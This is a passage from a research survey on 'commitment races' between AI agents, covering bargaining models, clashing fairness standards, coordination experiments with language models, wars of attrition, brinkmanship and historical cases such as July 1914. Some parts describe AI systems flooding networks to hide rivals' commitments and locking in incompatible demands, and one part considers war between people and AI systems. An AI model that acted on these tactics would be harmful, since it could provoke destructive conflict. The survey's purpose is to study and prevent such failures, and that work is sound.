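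That exception matters for the race because crude commitments may also be the first ones available. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that unconditional commitments by a single agent may be the most accessible, since the agent needs only a way to change its own options or incentives. Conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says may be impractical.

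On the other hand, Leskelä thinks early AI systems might be bad at convincing others of their commitments, and improve only after redesigning themselves to be more transparent. This would weaken the early incentive to race, since nobody concedes to a commitment they don't believe. But systems that overestimated how convincing they were could still clash.

### Locking in before anyone can check

Even a perfectly credible commitment takes time to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and both may do so before either can verify the other's commitment. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

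Suppose verification takes one hour and the first system locks in its demand at noon. The second system can't confirm this until one o'clock. If it locks in its own demand at half past twelve, it does so without being able to confirm what the other has done, just as the first one did. If it had waited until after one, it could have taken the remaining 40%.

The danger depends on how close together the two systems commit. If each independently commits at a random time during the same day, the chance that they do so within an hour of each other is about 8%. If both rush and commit within the same four hours, the chance is 44%, and if both commit within the same hour, it is certain. These figures follow from the invented one-hour delay and do not appear in the agenda. Racing therefore makes a blind clash more likely even if neither side demands more than before.

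Faster verification would help, but some agents may prefer to slow it down for others. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) predicts that deployed agents with commitment devices would compete to be the "Stackelberg player", economists' term for a party that commits first and lets the others respond. An agent might flood a communication network with traffic so that a mediator never sees its rivals' commitments. This too is a prediction, though people already flood networks for other reasons.

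Each system could promise to drop its 60% demand if it discovers a clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, however, a system may keep its commitment unconditional because it fears that others would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

### DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) gives a more general account, in which agents have many more choices than a fixed demand. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, such as computing power or the money at stake in a lawsuit. Each eventually commits to a program that takes in information about the other's program and the situation, and determines what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept this. Otherwise, it would insist on at least half and fight if Bob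 disagrees.

The model divides events at a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. They bargain after T. Before T, each can commit to some constraint on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. A constraint can be partial. For example, an agent might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a certain decision theory, or publish a norm of impartiality without specifying its exact demand. An agent doesn't have to settle everything at the start, which reduces some of the pressure Kokotajlo describes, but the two agents' early constraints can still be incompatible.

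An agent may protect itself by refusing to observe the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to a high demand, which is worth doing only if it will influence her. If she can show him that she isn't looking, he no longer has a reason to commit to it. The risk is that Bob also refuses to look, and both then commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

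DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why an agent might refuse to look at another agent's program even when looking is free and instant. Suppose that Alice registers her program on a server that both sides trust, and Bob can read it before choosing his own. Alice may reason that if Bob looks, he probably means to adapt to what he finds and is therefore likely to concede, so she includes a clause that demands more if he has looked. Bob can foresee that looking would avoid a fight but probably get him a worse deal, while committing without looking might get him a better deal or lead to conflict.

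With a prize of 10, suppose Alice's program demands 8 if Bob has looked, leaving him 2. If he commits to 5 without looking, he gets 5 if her program allows it and nothing if it doesn't. Not looking is then better on average if he thinks the chance of agreement is above 40%. If he would also lose 5 in a conflict, the chance has to be above 70%. The argument requires that Alice can tell whether Bob has looked, or whether his choice depended on her demands, because if he could look in secret, he would have no reason to stay ignorant. Her program doesn't need a clause about looking, since she could watch the server and lock in a high demand once he has looked.

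Agents that reason alike might escape this problem. If Bob believes that Alice decides by the same procedure, he can treat his own choice of a moderate demand as strong evidence that she will choose one too. DiGiovanni doubts that such cases will be common enough, because two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts.

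The same uncertainty is why the model does not assume a Nash equilibrium, which would in effect require each agent to guess the other's strategy correctly. That is hard when the range of possible programs is huge, and these agents may also have a reason to avoid the information that would let them do so. Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction of conflict didn't need correct guesses either, but their negotiators could rule out all but two choices. DiGiovanni's agents can't narrow the options that far, and the model leaves open what they will believe about each other.

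DiGiovanni considers several defences of the equilibrium assumption. Agents could learn about each other from past behaviour, but that behaviour may come from disputes with lower stakes, and the agents may have changed their minds since. They could imagine themselves in each other's position, but this works only between agents that think very alike, and there may be several groups that think differently from one another. A third defence is that agents play equilibria in practice, but people routinely depart from them even in games with far fewer strategies.

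The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that there are only two agents, so reputation plays no explicit part. It also leaves out the choices of the companies that build the systems. DiGiovanni rejects the claim that clashes are inevitable, and is wary of the phrase "commitment races" because of its associations. DiGiovanni argues that capable agents with every means of avoiding a clash might still decline to use them. How often they would do so depends on beliefs that the model does not try to predict.

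## Fair-minded agents who disagree about what is fair

Agents in a commitment race try to get the larger share, but two agents can clash even if each refuses only what it sincerely considers unfair. If they have different ideas of fairness, their demands can add up to more than there is to divide. In Ellingsen's model, fair agents agreed because they all took "fair" to mean half. When the two sides are in different situations, more than one division can seem fair.

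### Two standards of fairness

Suppose a small firm and a large firm can gain a total of 100 from a joint project, but get nothing if they fail to agree. A regulator caps the small firm's gain at 50.

Economists call a rule for choosing one of the possible agreements a bargaining solution. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes two such rules as prominent, and both depend only on what each side gains beyond its disagreement payoff. The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. Here each firm gains 50, for a product of 2,500, while gains of 40 and 60 would give 2,400. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the gains as large as possible while keeping them in proportion to the most that each side could gain. The large firm could gain at most 100 and the small firm at most 50, so the large firm gets 66.7 and the small firm 33.3.

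If the small firm insists on its Nash share and the large firm on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 116.7, and both get nothing. If they held each other's standards, the small firm would ask for 33.3 and the large firm for 50, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. They clash only when each holds the standard that favours it. That may be common even among sincere agents, since each side has the most reason to look for arguments in its own favour.

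Both firms have a good case. Without the cap, either solution would give them 50 each. The small firm can say that the cap rules out only agreements nobody would have chosen, so it should not change the split. The large firm can reply that an equal split gives the small firm the most it could get and the large firm only half of its maximum.

A more general argument against the Nash solution is that it can also leave a partner worse off when one plan improves and none gets worse for that partner. Suppose two partners can choose among three plans, or any mixture of them. The plans give the partners 0 and 100, 75 and 75, or 100 and 0. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each partner 75. If the third plan improves to give 100 and 70, the Nash solution switches to it, and the second partner drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both partners about 77.

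In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that alter themselves to punish bullying. One might regard any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they finally meet, each sees the other as the bully.

A fair-minded agent could still accept an unfair offer to avoid a disaster. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges gives several reasons why an AI system might refuse even if war would follow. A commitment to refuse unfair offers makes a system harder to exploit, so developers might build in such a commitment, or it might emerge in training. The system might also learn to refuse such offers by imitating people.

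Agreeing on a standard may not prevent conflict either, because the two sides can disagree about the facts. Suppose both firms accept the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but the small firm expects the regulator to lift the cap. The small firm then claims 50, the large firm still claims 66.7, and they clash exactly as before.

### Learning agents with different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in agents that learn by trial and error. In the paper, "normative disagreement" means that agents follow different principles for choosing among agreements that would benefit both.

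One of their games is a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. In the symmetric version, each player gets 3 from their preferred concert and 2 from the other, so tossing a coin is an obvious solution. In the asymmetric version, Bach gives the players 4 and 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between the two gives the largest product of average payoffs, 3 times 1.5. A reasonable principle therefore supports each of the three options.

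In the other game, two players collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both players to pick them up, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can also pick up certain coins alone. The players' combined payoff is highest if they always go for the shared coins, but a principle that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone.

Stastny and colleagues used two training methods. In the first, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent considers how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns to cooperate according to a chosen principle and to punish a partner that seems to defect.

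They then paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually still cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than with their original training partners if both followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents, which had not been given a principle, also had trouble coordinating because different training runs had settled on different concerts.

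The table shows scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result according to at least one of the principles.

| | Column player: highest total | Column player: less inequality | Column player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Row player: less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
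| **Row player: accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner's attempt to be fair for defection and punished it. But a pairing that scored 0.12 scored 0.92 when the two agents swapped principles. The reason is probably the same as with the two firms, which clash only if each holds the standard that favours it.

Stastny and colleagues call an agent "norm-adaptive" if it accepts either principle. It first checks whether its partner is following another principle on its list. If so, it picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed principles. In the worst pairing, making the column player norm-adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69.

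However, when an adaptive agent meets an agent that accepts only one principle, the adaptive agent always follows that principle. Each developer therefore gains by shortening its own agent's list of acceptable principles, as long as the other developer doesn't do the same. This is Chicken again, with principles in place of demands. Stastny and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability. They also prove that, under certain conditions, two agents that each follow an optimal strategy for their own principle can punish each other permanently.

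Levi, Lu and colleagues later explained in *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) why LOLA and similar methods do badly in Chicken. An agent trained this way behaves roughly as if it had moved first and the other agent would make the best reply, so two such agents both drive straight ahead. In the paper's version of Chicken, each then gets −100 instead of the +1 it was in effect counting on.

Levi and colleagues tried giving the agents a fairer goal. Maximising the payoff of the worse-off player prevents the crash in Chicken, but it doesn't help in Bach or Stravinsky, where both concerts score equally well by that measure. Minimising the difference between the payoffs works there but fails in a third game. Since they knew of no principle that works in every game, they let agents try several over many rounds of training and keep whichever earned them the most. These agents became selfish when they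 played against a simple learner, but when they played against each other they learned to use the fairer principles and stopped crashing. However, they had many crashes to learn from, and two powerful systems in a single serious dispute would not.

### Why practice with copies fails with strangers

Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. If several conventions would work equally well, chance early in training can decide which one the agent learns. Its copies learn the same convention, so it never trains with a partner that uses a different one.

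Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, show how large the effect can be in Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which all players share one score. In one kitchen, agents trained by self-play averaged 172 with their training partners, but only 36 with agents from other runs of the same method. In another, the figures were 154 and −55.

Conventions can also come from training data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment with two language models, one trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

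Language models can reason about a partner they have never met, but this doesn't always help. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested several models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other guesses which. The first player can switch a light on or off as a signal, or spend 5 to reveal the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10, and a wrong one loses 10. The light has no set meaning, so the sensible choice is to reveal the animal and keep 5. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 treated dog as the natural meaning of "on".

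Newer systems do much better. Chirra and colleagues asked coding agents, which are language models that can write and test software, to write programs that would play well with strangers. The agents couldn't see programs from other runs, so each had to test its program with copies of it or with partners it had written. In the first kitchen, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 when paired with copies of themselves and 196 when paired with programs from the model's other runs. Programs by models from different companies also worked well together, but those by weaker models did less well.

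This is good evidence that more capable systems can avoid arbitrary conventions. But the players in these games have a common payoff, so nobody loses by adopting a partner's convention. In bargaining, adopting the other side's standard usually means taking a smaller share.

Language models often reach agreement when their interests conflict. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) finds that they agree easily in simulated trade, but often on inefficient or unfair deals. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), 69.4% of 1,080 negotiations ended in agreement, and pairs with fairness-oriented goals generally agreed more often than pairs in which both agents were aggressive. Fair-mindedness therefore seems to help agents reach a deal, though it doesn't guarantee one.

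### Written standards and focal points

Agents can prevent such clashes by agreeing on a standard in advance. Chirra and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. They gave the coding agents a written description of conventions that human players use. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 18.5 on average when paired with an unfamiliar program that follows those conventions, compared with 7.4 without the description.

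Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their models a short shared text of general principles, such as not relying on arbitrary conventions. With this text, models in the animal game consistently revealed the animal. The text also helped in several other games, but it sometimes made the models so cautious that they missed the chance to develop a convention during play.

Written standards are easiest to adopt when nobody minds which one is chosen. Two firms that already know their positions would mind, so they would have to negotiate over which bargaining solution to write down.

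Without an agreement, the two sides might rely on a focal point, an option that each expects the other to choose because it stands out. An equal split is the obvious one when both sides are in the same position. In the example of the two firms, 50 each also stands out, but only if the firms count in money. If a unit of profit is worth twice as much to the small firm, the Nash solution is worth 100 to the small firm and 50 to the large one, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is worth 66.7 to each. Both solutions still select the same agreements, but now the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution looks equal instead of the Nash solution.

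Even agents with identical interests can disagree about which option stands out. In another game by Hayler and colleagues, two agents had to choose the same lever. One lever had the highest payoff, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

Using copies of a single model doesn't fully solve the problem. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that copies can benefit from knowing they are alike when they need to make the same choice. But in games like Chicken, where they need to make different choices, they tend to make the same one because they have no way to determine which copy should give way.

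Another proposal is to reject unfair offers only some of the time, so that a difference in standards doesn't always end in a clash.

### Should developers settle the matter?

Torges argues that aligning each AI system with what its developers want would not prevent these clashes. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to it in the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also predicts that systems aligned with different users will compete to some extent, because their users do.

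Torges also doubts that greater intelligence would be enough. Two systems that disagree about fairness could look for a way to choose between their standards, but any method will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the method too, and the same problem would recur at each further level.

Developers may find it easier to agree because they know less about how each standard would affect them. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to end up as the small firm or the large one. Both standards are then worth 50 to it on average, and a clash is worth nothing, so it does better by accepting either standard than by clashing. Once it knows which firm it is, one standard is worth 16.7 more to it than the other. Torges adds that people's fear of losses should also make them keener to avoid a catastrophe than to win a better share.

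Developers could make their systems compatible, for example by training them on the same principle of fairness or giving human trainers the same instructions. They could instead build one system together. Torges prefers a joint system because it removes the need for separate systems to bargain, but suspects that developers would find compatible systems easier to organise. He knows of no case in which separate parties merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem.

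This argument faces several objections, many of which Torges raises himself. Capable systems might reason their way to a standard that both can accept, which need not be the best one as long as both prefer it to fighting. If the two firms tossed a coin between the two solutions, the small firm would get 41.7 on average and the large firm 58.3. Either could hold out for a better method, but it would be risking a large loss for a small gain. Agents may well stop at some standard even though, as the regress shows, reason alone doesn't force them to stop at any particular one.

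Developers might also solve the problem without planning to. If early systems deal badly with each other while little is at stake, their developers can adjust them until they cooperate. Or many developers might buy the same bargaining software from another company. An unplanned solution seems plausible if progress is gradual, but less so if the first serious dispute comes soon after systems become powerful.

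Developers may also fail to agree, for the same reasons as their systems. In a close race, each may fix its system's standard before seeing what the other has chosen. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may hold out for the standard it prefers. A developer with a clear lead may already know which position its system will be in, and so lack the ignorance that was supposed to make agreement easy.

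Alignment alone doesn't seem to guarantee compatible standards of fairness, but that doesn't make a catastrophic clash likely. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests a more modest goal for developers, which is to teach early systems to reason about commitments well enough to avoid locking in anything disastrous while they work out how to bargain.

Testing systems from different developers together would expose some incompatibilities before deployment. Torges suggests doing this through shared training environments and tournaments. He also considers requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones. Later developers would then adapt to whatever standard the first had chosen, so every developer would have a reason to deploy first.

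## From incompatible positions to escalation

In most of the models so far, two sides with incompatible demands immediately receive their disagreement payoffs. But a union and a company with incompatible demands may endure a strike for months, and either could give in on any day. Theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose from delay until one gives in.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) shows how such a contest can start even when both sides are free to yield. Each side has a small chance of being rigid, and its opponent can't tell whether it is. A side that reveals its flexibility soon has to concede, because an opponent who may be rigid can keep waiting. Flexible sides therefore imitate rigid ones, like the fakes in the two-type population. Each then holds out, hoping that the other is also pretending and will give up first.

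### How long a stand-off lasts

Suppose each side demands 6 out of a prize of 10, and both discount future payoffs at 10% a year. A flexible side can concede now and take 4. Waiting a year reduces the value of those 4 by about 0.4, but if the other side concedes in the meantime, the side that waited gets 6, a gain of 2. Waiting and conceding are therefore equally good if the other side concedes at a rate of 0.4/2, or 0.2 a year.

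More generally, let the prize be 1, each side's demand a and the discount rate r. A side that waits for a short time dt loses r(1 − a)dt. If the other side concedes at rate λ, it concedes in that time with probability λdt, and the side that waited gains a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. Setting the loss equal to the expected gain gives λ = r(1 − a)/(2a − 1).

If the other side conceded faster than this, a flexible side would always wait, and if it conceded more slowly, a flexible side would give up at once. In equilibrium, each side therefore concedes at this rate, with random timing.

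The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be truly rigid. With a demand of 6, the chance that a given side is still holding out after t years is e^(−0.2t). If 1% of sides are rigid, every flexible side has conceded by the time this chance falls to 1%, which takes about 23 years. Most stand-offs are much shorter, and the average is about two and a half years. Both sides are rigid in only one in 10,000 cases, so nearly all the waste comes from delay rather than from disputes that never end.

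The next table applies the formula to other demands, with the same discount rate and the same 1% chance of rigidity.

| Each side's demand | Concession rate per year | Half of stand-offs end within | Last flexible side concedes by | Share of the prize's value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.45 | 9 months | 10 years | over 10% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 21 months | 23 years | over 20% |
| 7 | 0.075 | 4.6 years | 61 years | over 40% |
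| 8 | 0.033 | 10 years | 138 years | over 60% |

The loss arises because a flexible side does no better on average than if it had conceded immediately. With demands of 6, each flexible side expects 4, so two of them expect a total of 8 out of 10. As long as the demands stay fixed, making rigid sides rarer doesn't reduce this loss. If only one side in 1,000 were rigid, a stand-off could last up to 35 years instead of 23.

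### Reputation and moderation

The two sides may not be equally likely to be rigid. Suppose one side has a 10% chance of being rigid and the other only 1%. If both conceded at a rate of 0.2 a year from the start, anyone still holding out on the first side after 11.5 years would certainly be rigid, and a flexible opponent would give up immediately. But then the first side would stop conceding just before that moment and wait for the opponent to give up, which breaks the pattern. Abreu and Gul show that the side with the weaker reputation for rigidity must make up the difference by sometimes conceding at the very start. In this example, it does so 90% of the time. A flexible side averages 5.8 if it has the stronger reputation and 4 if it has the weaker one.

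Each side therefore has a reason to seem as stubborn as possible. But demanding less also strengthens a side's position, because its opponent then loses less by giving in. If one side demands 5.5, the other demands 6, and each has a 1% chance of being rigid, the side demanding 6 concedes immediately about 40% of the time. The side demanding 5.5 gets 4.6 on average, compared with 4 if it had also demanded 6.

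This reverses the ratchet in the earlier models, where a higher demand always beat a lower one. The advantage of demanding less grows as rigid agents become rarer. Abreu and Gul prove that delay then disappears, provided there are rigid agents with many different demands to imitate. Two equally patient sides each get half.

That encouraging result depends on what rigid agents are like. In Abreu and Gul's model, rigid agents never choose their demands. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) lets them choose, though they still can't concede afterwards, and finds that delays of any length can then occur even if rigid agents are very rare. This is because a high demand may be more convincing than a moderate one if people expect only a stubborn side to make it. Sanktjohanser's example is a political leader who privately knows that retreat would be ruinous and picks a demand accordingly.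 An employee with fixed instructions and no way to contact the manager is closer to Abreu and Gul's rigid agent.

In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), two negotiators commit to incompatible offers, and each commitment binds until it wears off at a random time. They reach agreement as soon as one commitment lapses, whereas in their 2008 model the prize was destroyed if both commitments held. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms become.

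The two kinds of stand-off may look identical from the outside. If each side's commitment lapses at a rate of 20% a year, the first lapse comes after two and a half years on average, as in the example with demands of 6. But if both negotiators really are bound, convincing each that the other is only pretending wouldn't help. They need an event that releases one of them, such as an election or a change of leadership.

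### When retreat becomes more expensive

In a war of attrition, every day of delay hurts both sides. A state that makes a public threat faces a revoking cost instead, as in Crawford's model. Political scientists call it an audience cost, because it comes from voters or other supporters who punish a leader for retreating. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which audience costs rise as the public confrontation continues. At each moment, a leader can attack, back down or escalate.

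In a hypothetical example, two states each publicly demand 6 out of 10, and a war would be worth 2 to each. Audience costs start at zero and rise by 0.5 a week. At first, a state that backs down alone gets 4, so yielding is better than war. If both back down, they get 5 each. These payoffs of 6, 5, 4 and 2 make the game Chicken.

After four weeks, backing down alone is worth only 2, the same as war. From then on, each state, though flexible when the crisis began, does better to stand firm whatever the other does. Both would still gain by backing down together, so the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. After six weeks, even a joint retreat to 5 each is worth only 2 to each state, because each leader incurs an audience cost of 3. Beyond that point, any public agreement leaves at least one state no better off than war would.

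Chicken describes the choice on any single day of the first four weeks reasonably well, but it can't explain why a state would wait until the fifth week or what each side learns when the other hasn't yet backed down. Those questions need a model with several steps, such as Fearon's. In his model, rising audience costs help each leader find out whether the other really prefers war to a settlement, because a leader who was only bluffing would be keener to back down early.

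In the model, relative military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis is under way. The side that can generate larger audience costs is less likely to retreat, which Fearon expected to favour democracies. Sanktjohanser describes a later model by Ozyurt in which higher audience costs benefit a state only if it is already the stronger side in Abreu and Gul's sense, so two evenly matched states would gain nothing by raising them.

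It is also doubtful that leaders can raise audience costs step by step. Trager and Vavreck (2011) report in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz found backing down becomes more damaging once fighting has begun, but found no sign that shows of force make it more damaging beforehand. Clear examples from real crises are also scarce. Leaders tend to avoid threats that leave them no way out, and voters often care more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. Autocrats may also face powerful elites who can punish them, which weakens the case for a democratic advantage.

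Even where audience costs exist, they don't always push towards war. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), which estimates a model of repeated crises, notes that a country may accept a large audience cost today if it expects the resulting peace to last. The prospect of such costs can also deter leaders from starting disputes. The six-week timetable above is therefore a better illustration of how states could lock themselves in than of how they usually do.

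### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because no sane leader would deliberately carry it out. Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* is the "threat that leaves something to chance". In this tactic, known as brinkmanship, a state takes steps that might lead to disaster through an accident or a misunderstanding, without ever having to choose disaster. Schelling pictures the brink as a curved slope on which a person may slip, rather than a cliff edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

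In an invented example, the winner of a dispute gets 7, the side that yields gets 3, and a disaster gives each side −97. Each day the dispute continues carries a 2% risk of disaster. Compared with yielding now, holding out for one more day lowers a side's expected payoff by about 2 because of that risk, but the side gains 4 if the other yields. Holding out is therefore worthwhile once the chance that the other side yields that day is just over half. If the daily risk is 1%, a chance of about a quarter is enough.

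Brinkmanship is thus a war of attrition in which the sides endure risk instead of delay. A risk that seems tolerable on any one day accumulates, so a 2% daily risk becomes an 18% chance of disaster over ten days. Unlike the clashes in the earlier models, this disaster can happen when neither side is committed, even if both were about to yield the next morning.

### Other reasons for a costly war

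War always destroys something, so two states could both gain by agreeing to its likely outcome without fighting. Powell (2006) calls their failure to do so the inefficiency puzzle of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Fearon gives three reasons why reasonable leaders might still end up at war.

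One cause of war is private information. If both states are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division satisfies both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more about both armies. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

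Announcing a willingness to fight changes nothing on its own, since every state would make whichever announcement worked best. A state can make its claim more convincing by mobilising troops or putting its leader's reputation at stake. These signals are informative because they are hard to take back, which also means they can bind the state that sends them. Two states that use them to try to clear up a misunderstanding may therefore end up with incompatible commitments.

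War can also happen because a state is unable to commit itself to peace. Suppose the $100 arrives every year for five years, and a war in the first year would decide who gets all of it. The two states are equally strong now, but from the second year on, state A would win 90% of the time. An equal split would give each state $250 in total, compared with $230 from fighting now. But once A is stronger, B can expect only $20 from a war over the remaining four years, so A can cut B's share to that amount. Even if A lets B have the whole first $100, B gets only about $120 and does better to attack now. Fearon points out that in such cases B fears the peace it will have to accept rather than a future attack.

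A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce an agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it.

Finally, the stakes may be indivisible. For example, two princes can't both take the Spanish throne, and a dispute over who would take it led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts. Clifton adds that a lottery settles a dispute over something like a holy site only if the loser is bound to accept the result. Otherwise the loser may still fight, so the problem is again that the two sides can't commit to a settlement.

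Clifton's classification, which builds on Fearon's, lists incompatible commitments separately, as a failure of coordination. In the $100 example, suppose both states know war is worth $30 to each, a reliable court would enforce any treaty between them, and money divides easily. None of Fearon's causes is present, but the states still fight if each has already bound itself to accept nothing less than $60.

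| Cause of war | What prevents a deal | What would make one possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Each side misjudges the other's strength or will to fight | Proof that the other side can trust |
| Inability to commit to peace | One side would later gain by breaking the deal | An enforceable treaty |
| Indivisible stakes | No available outcome is good enough for both | Side payments, or a lottery that both will honour |
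| Incompatible commitments | Each side has ruled out what the other would leave it | Learning of the other's commitment before making one's own, or a way out afterwards |

Real disputes often fall into more than one row. Abreu and Gul's stand-off depends on private information, since it would end at once if both sides knew that neither was truly rigid. But each side is unsure how the other will bargain, not how strong the other is, so comparing armies wouldn't help.

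### Too little commitment and too much

States may therefore go to war because they can't commit to keeping an agreement, or because they have already committed to incompatible demands. These explanations are compatible because they concern different kinds of commitment. In the five-year example, A needs to bind itself to keep paying B, and B would welcome that commitment because it limits what A can take. A state that binds itself to demand $60 instead limits what it can concede, at the other side's expense.

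Both sides must agree to the terms of a treaty, but either can commit to a demand alone, without knowing what the other is doing. A court that enforced treaties but ignored one-sided vows would therefore help to prevent the first kind of war without encouraging the second. A general power to bind oneself, such as the ability to rewrite one's own motives, would allow both kinds of commitment. Clifton accordingly warns that greater commitment ability could make clashes between AI systems more likely even as it solves other problems.

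However, a commitment to a demand can sometimes preserve peace. In Fearon's account, B would have no reason to attack early if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept a smaller share, since A would then have to keep giving B its current share. This works as long as A is free to yield, but if A had meanwhile bound itself to taking a larger share, the two commitments would clash in the second year.

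Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to a possible conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. One danger it identifies is a rapid shift in power. If AI systems keep getting stronger, people can't trust them to keep to today's terms, just as B can't trust A. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would reduce the need for promises about the future.

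A war between AI systems might also be harder to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or respect a border because both sides have cities and borders. AI systems may have neither, so the usual stopping points could be missing. This problem can arise without any commitment to a demand, but it would make a clash of commitments more destructive.

The order in which AI systems gain abilities could matter too. Clifton thinks early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other closely or build successors that reliably carry out a treaty. If crude one-sided commitments are easier to make, as Dafoe and colleagues suggest, such systems could make too many of them and too few of the commitments that treaties require.

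### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War looks at first like a clear case of states trapped by their own commitments. After a Serbian nationalist assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria-Hungary prepared to crush Serbia with secret German support. Russia backed Serbia, and France was allied with Russia. Each power had a plan for mobilising its army by rail, and within days of the first mobilisations most of Europe was at war.

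Historians disagree about how far those plans bound the people in charge. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed the war on the plans, which left little room for diplomacy once mobilisation had started. Germany's plan required an immediate attack on France through Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that leaders had not lost control, and that they understood what mobilisation would lead to and chose it anyway. Fritz Fischer made the stronger claim that German leaders wanted the war. If Fischer was right, 1914 is a poor example of conflict between cooperative agents, because at least one of them was not trying to avoid war.

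Some events support each view. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and ordered it again the next day, so he could still change course. On 1 August, however, when the Kaiser hoped that France might stay neutral and wanted to send the whole army east, his chief of staff, Moltke, told him it was impossible. The German plan did remove options, but only after leaders had let the crisis reach that point.

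Fearon puts more weight on private information. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany on 21 July that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to issue them even if it was bluffing. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany also hid how strongly it supported Austria, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. This may be why Britain's foreign secretary, Grey, did not give a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time retreat had become harder for Germany and Austria.

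On 26 July, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that France and Britain might back Russia without believing "that for us mobilization means war". He feared they might take it for a bluff and answer with one of their own. The danger was that the other side would not recognise a real commitment, which Slantchev illustrates with *Dr. Strangelove*.

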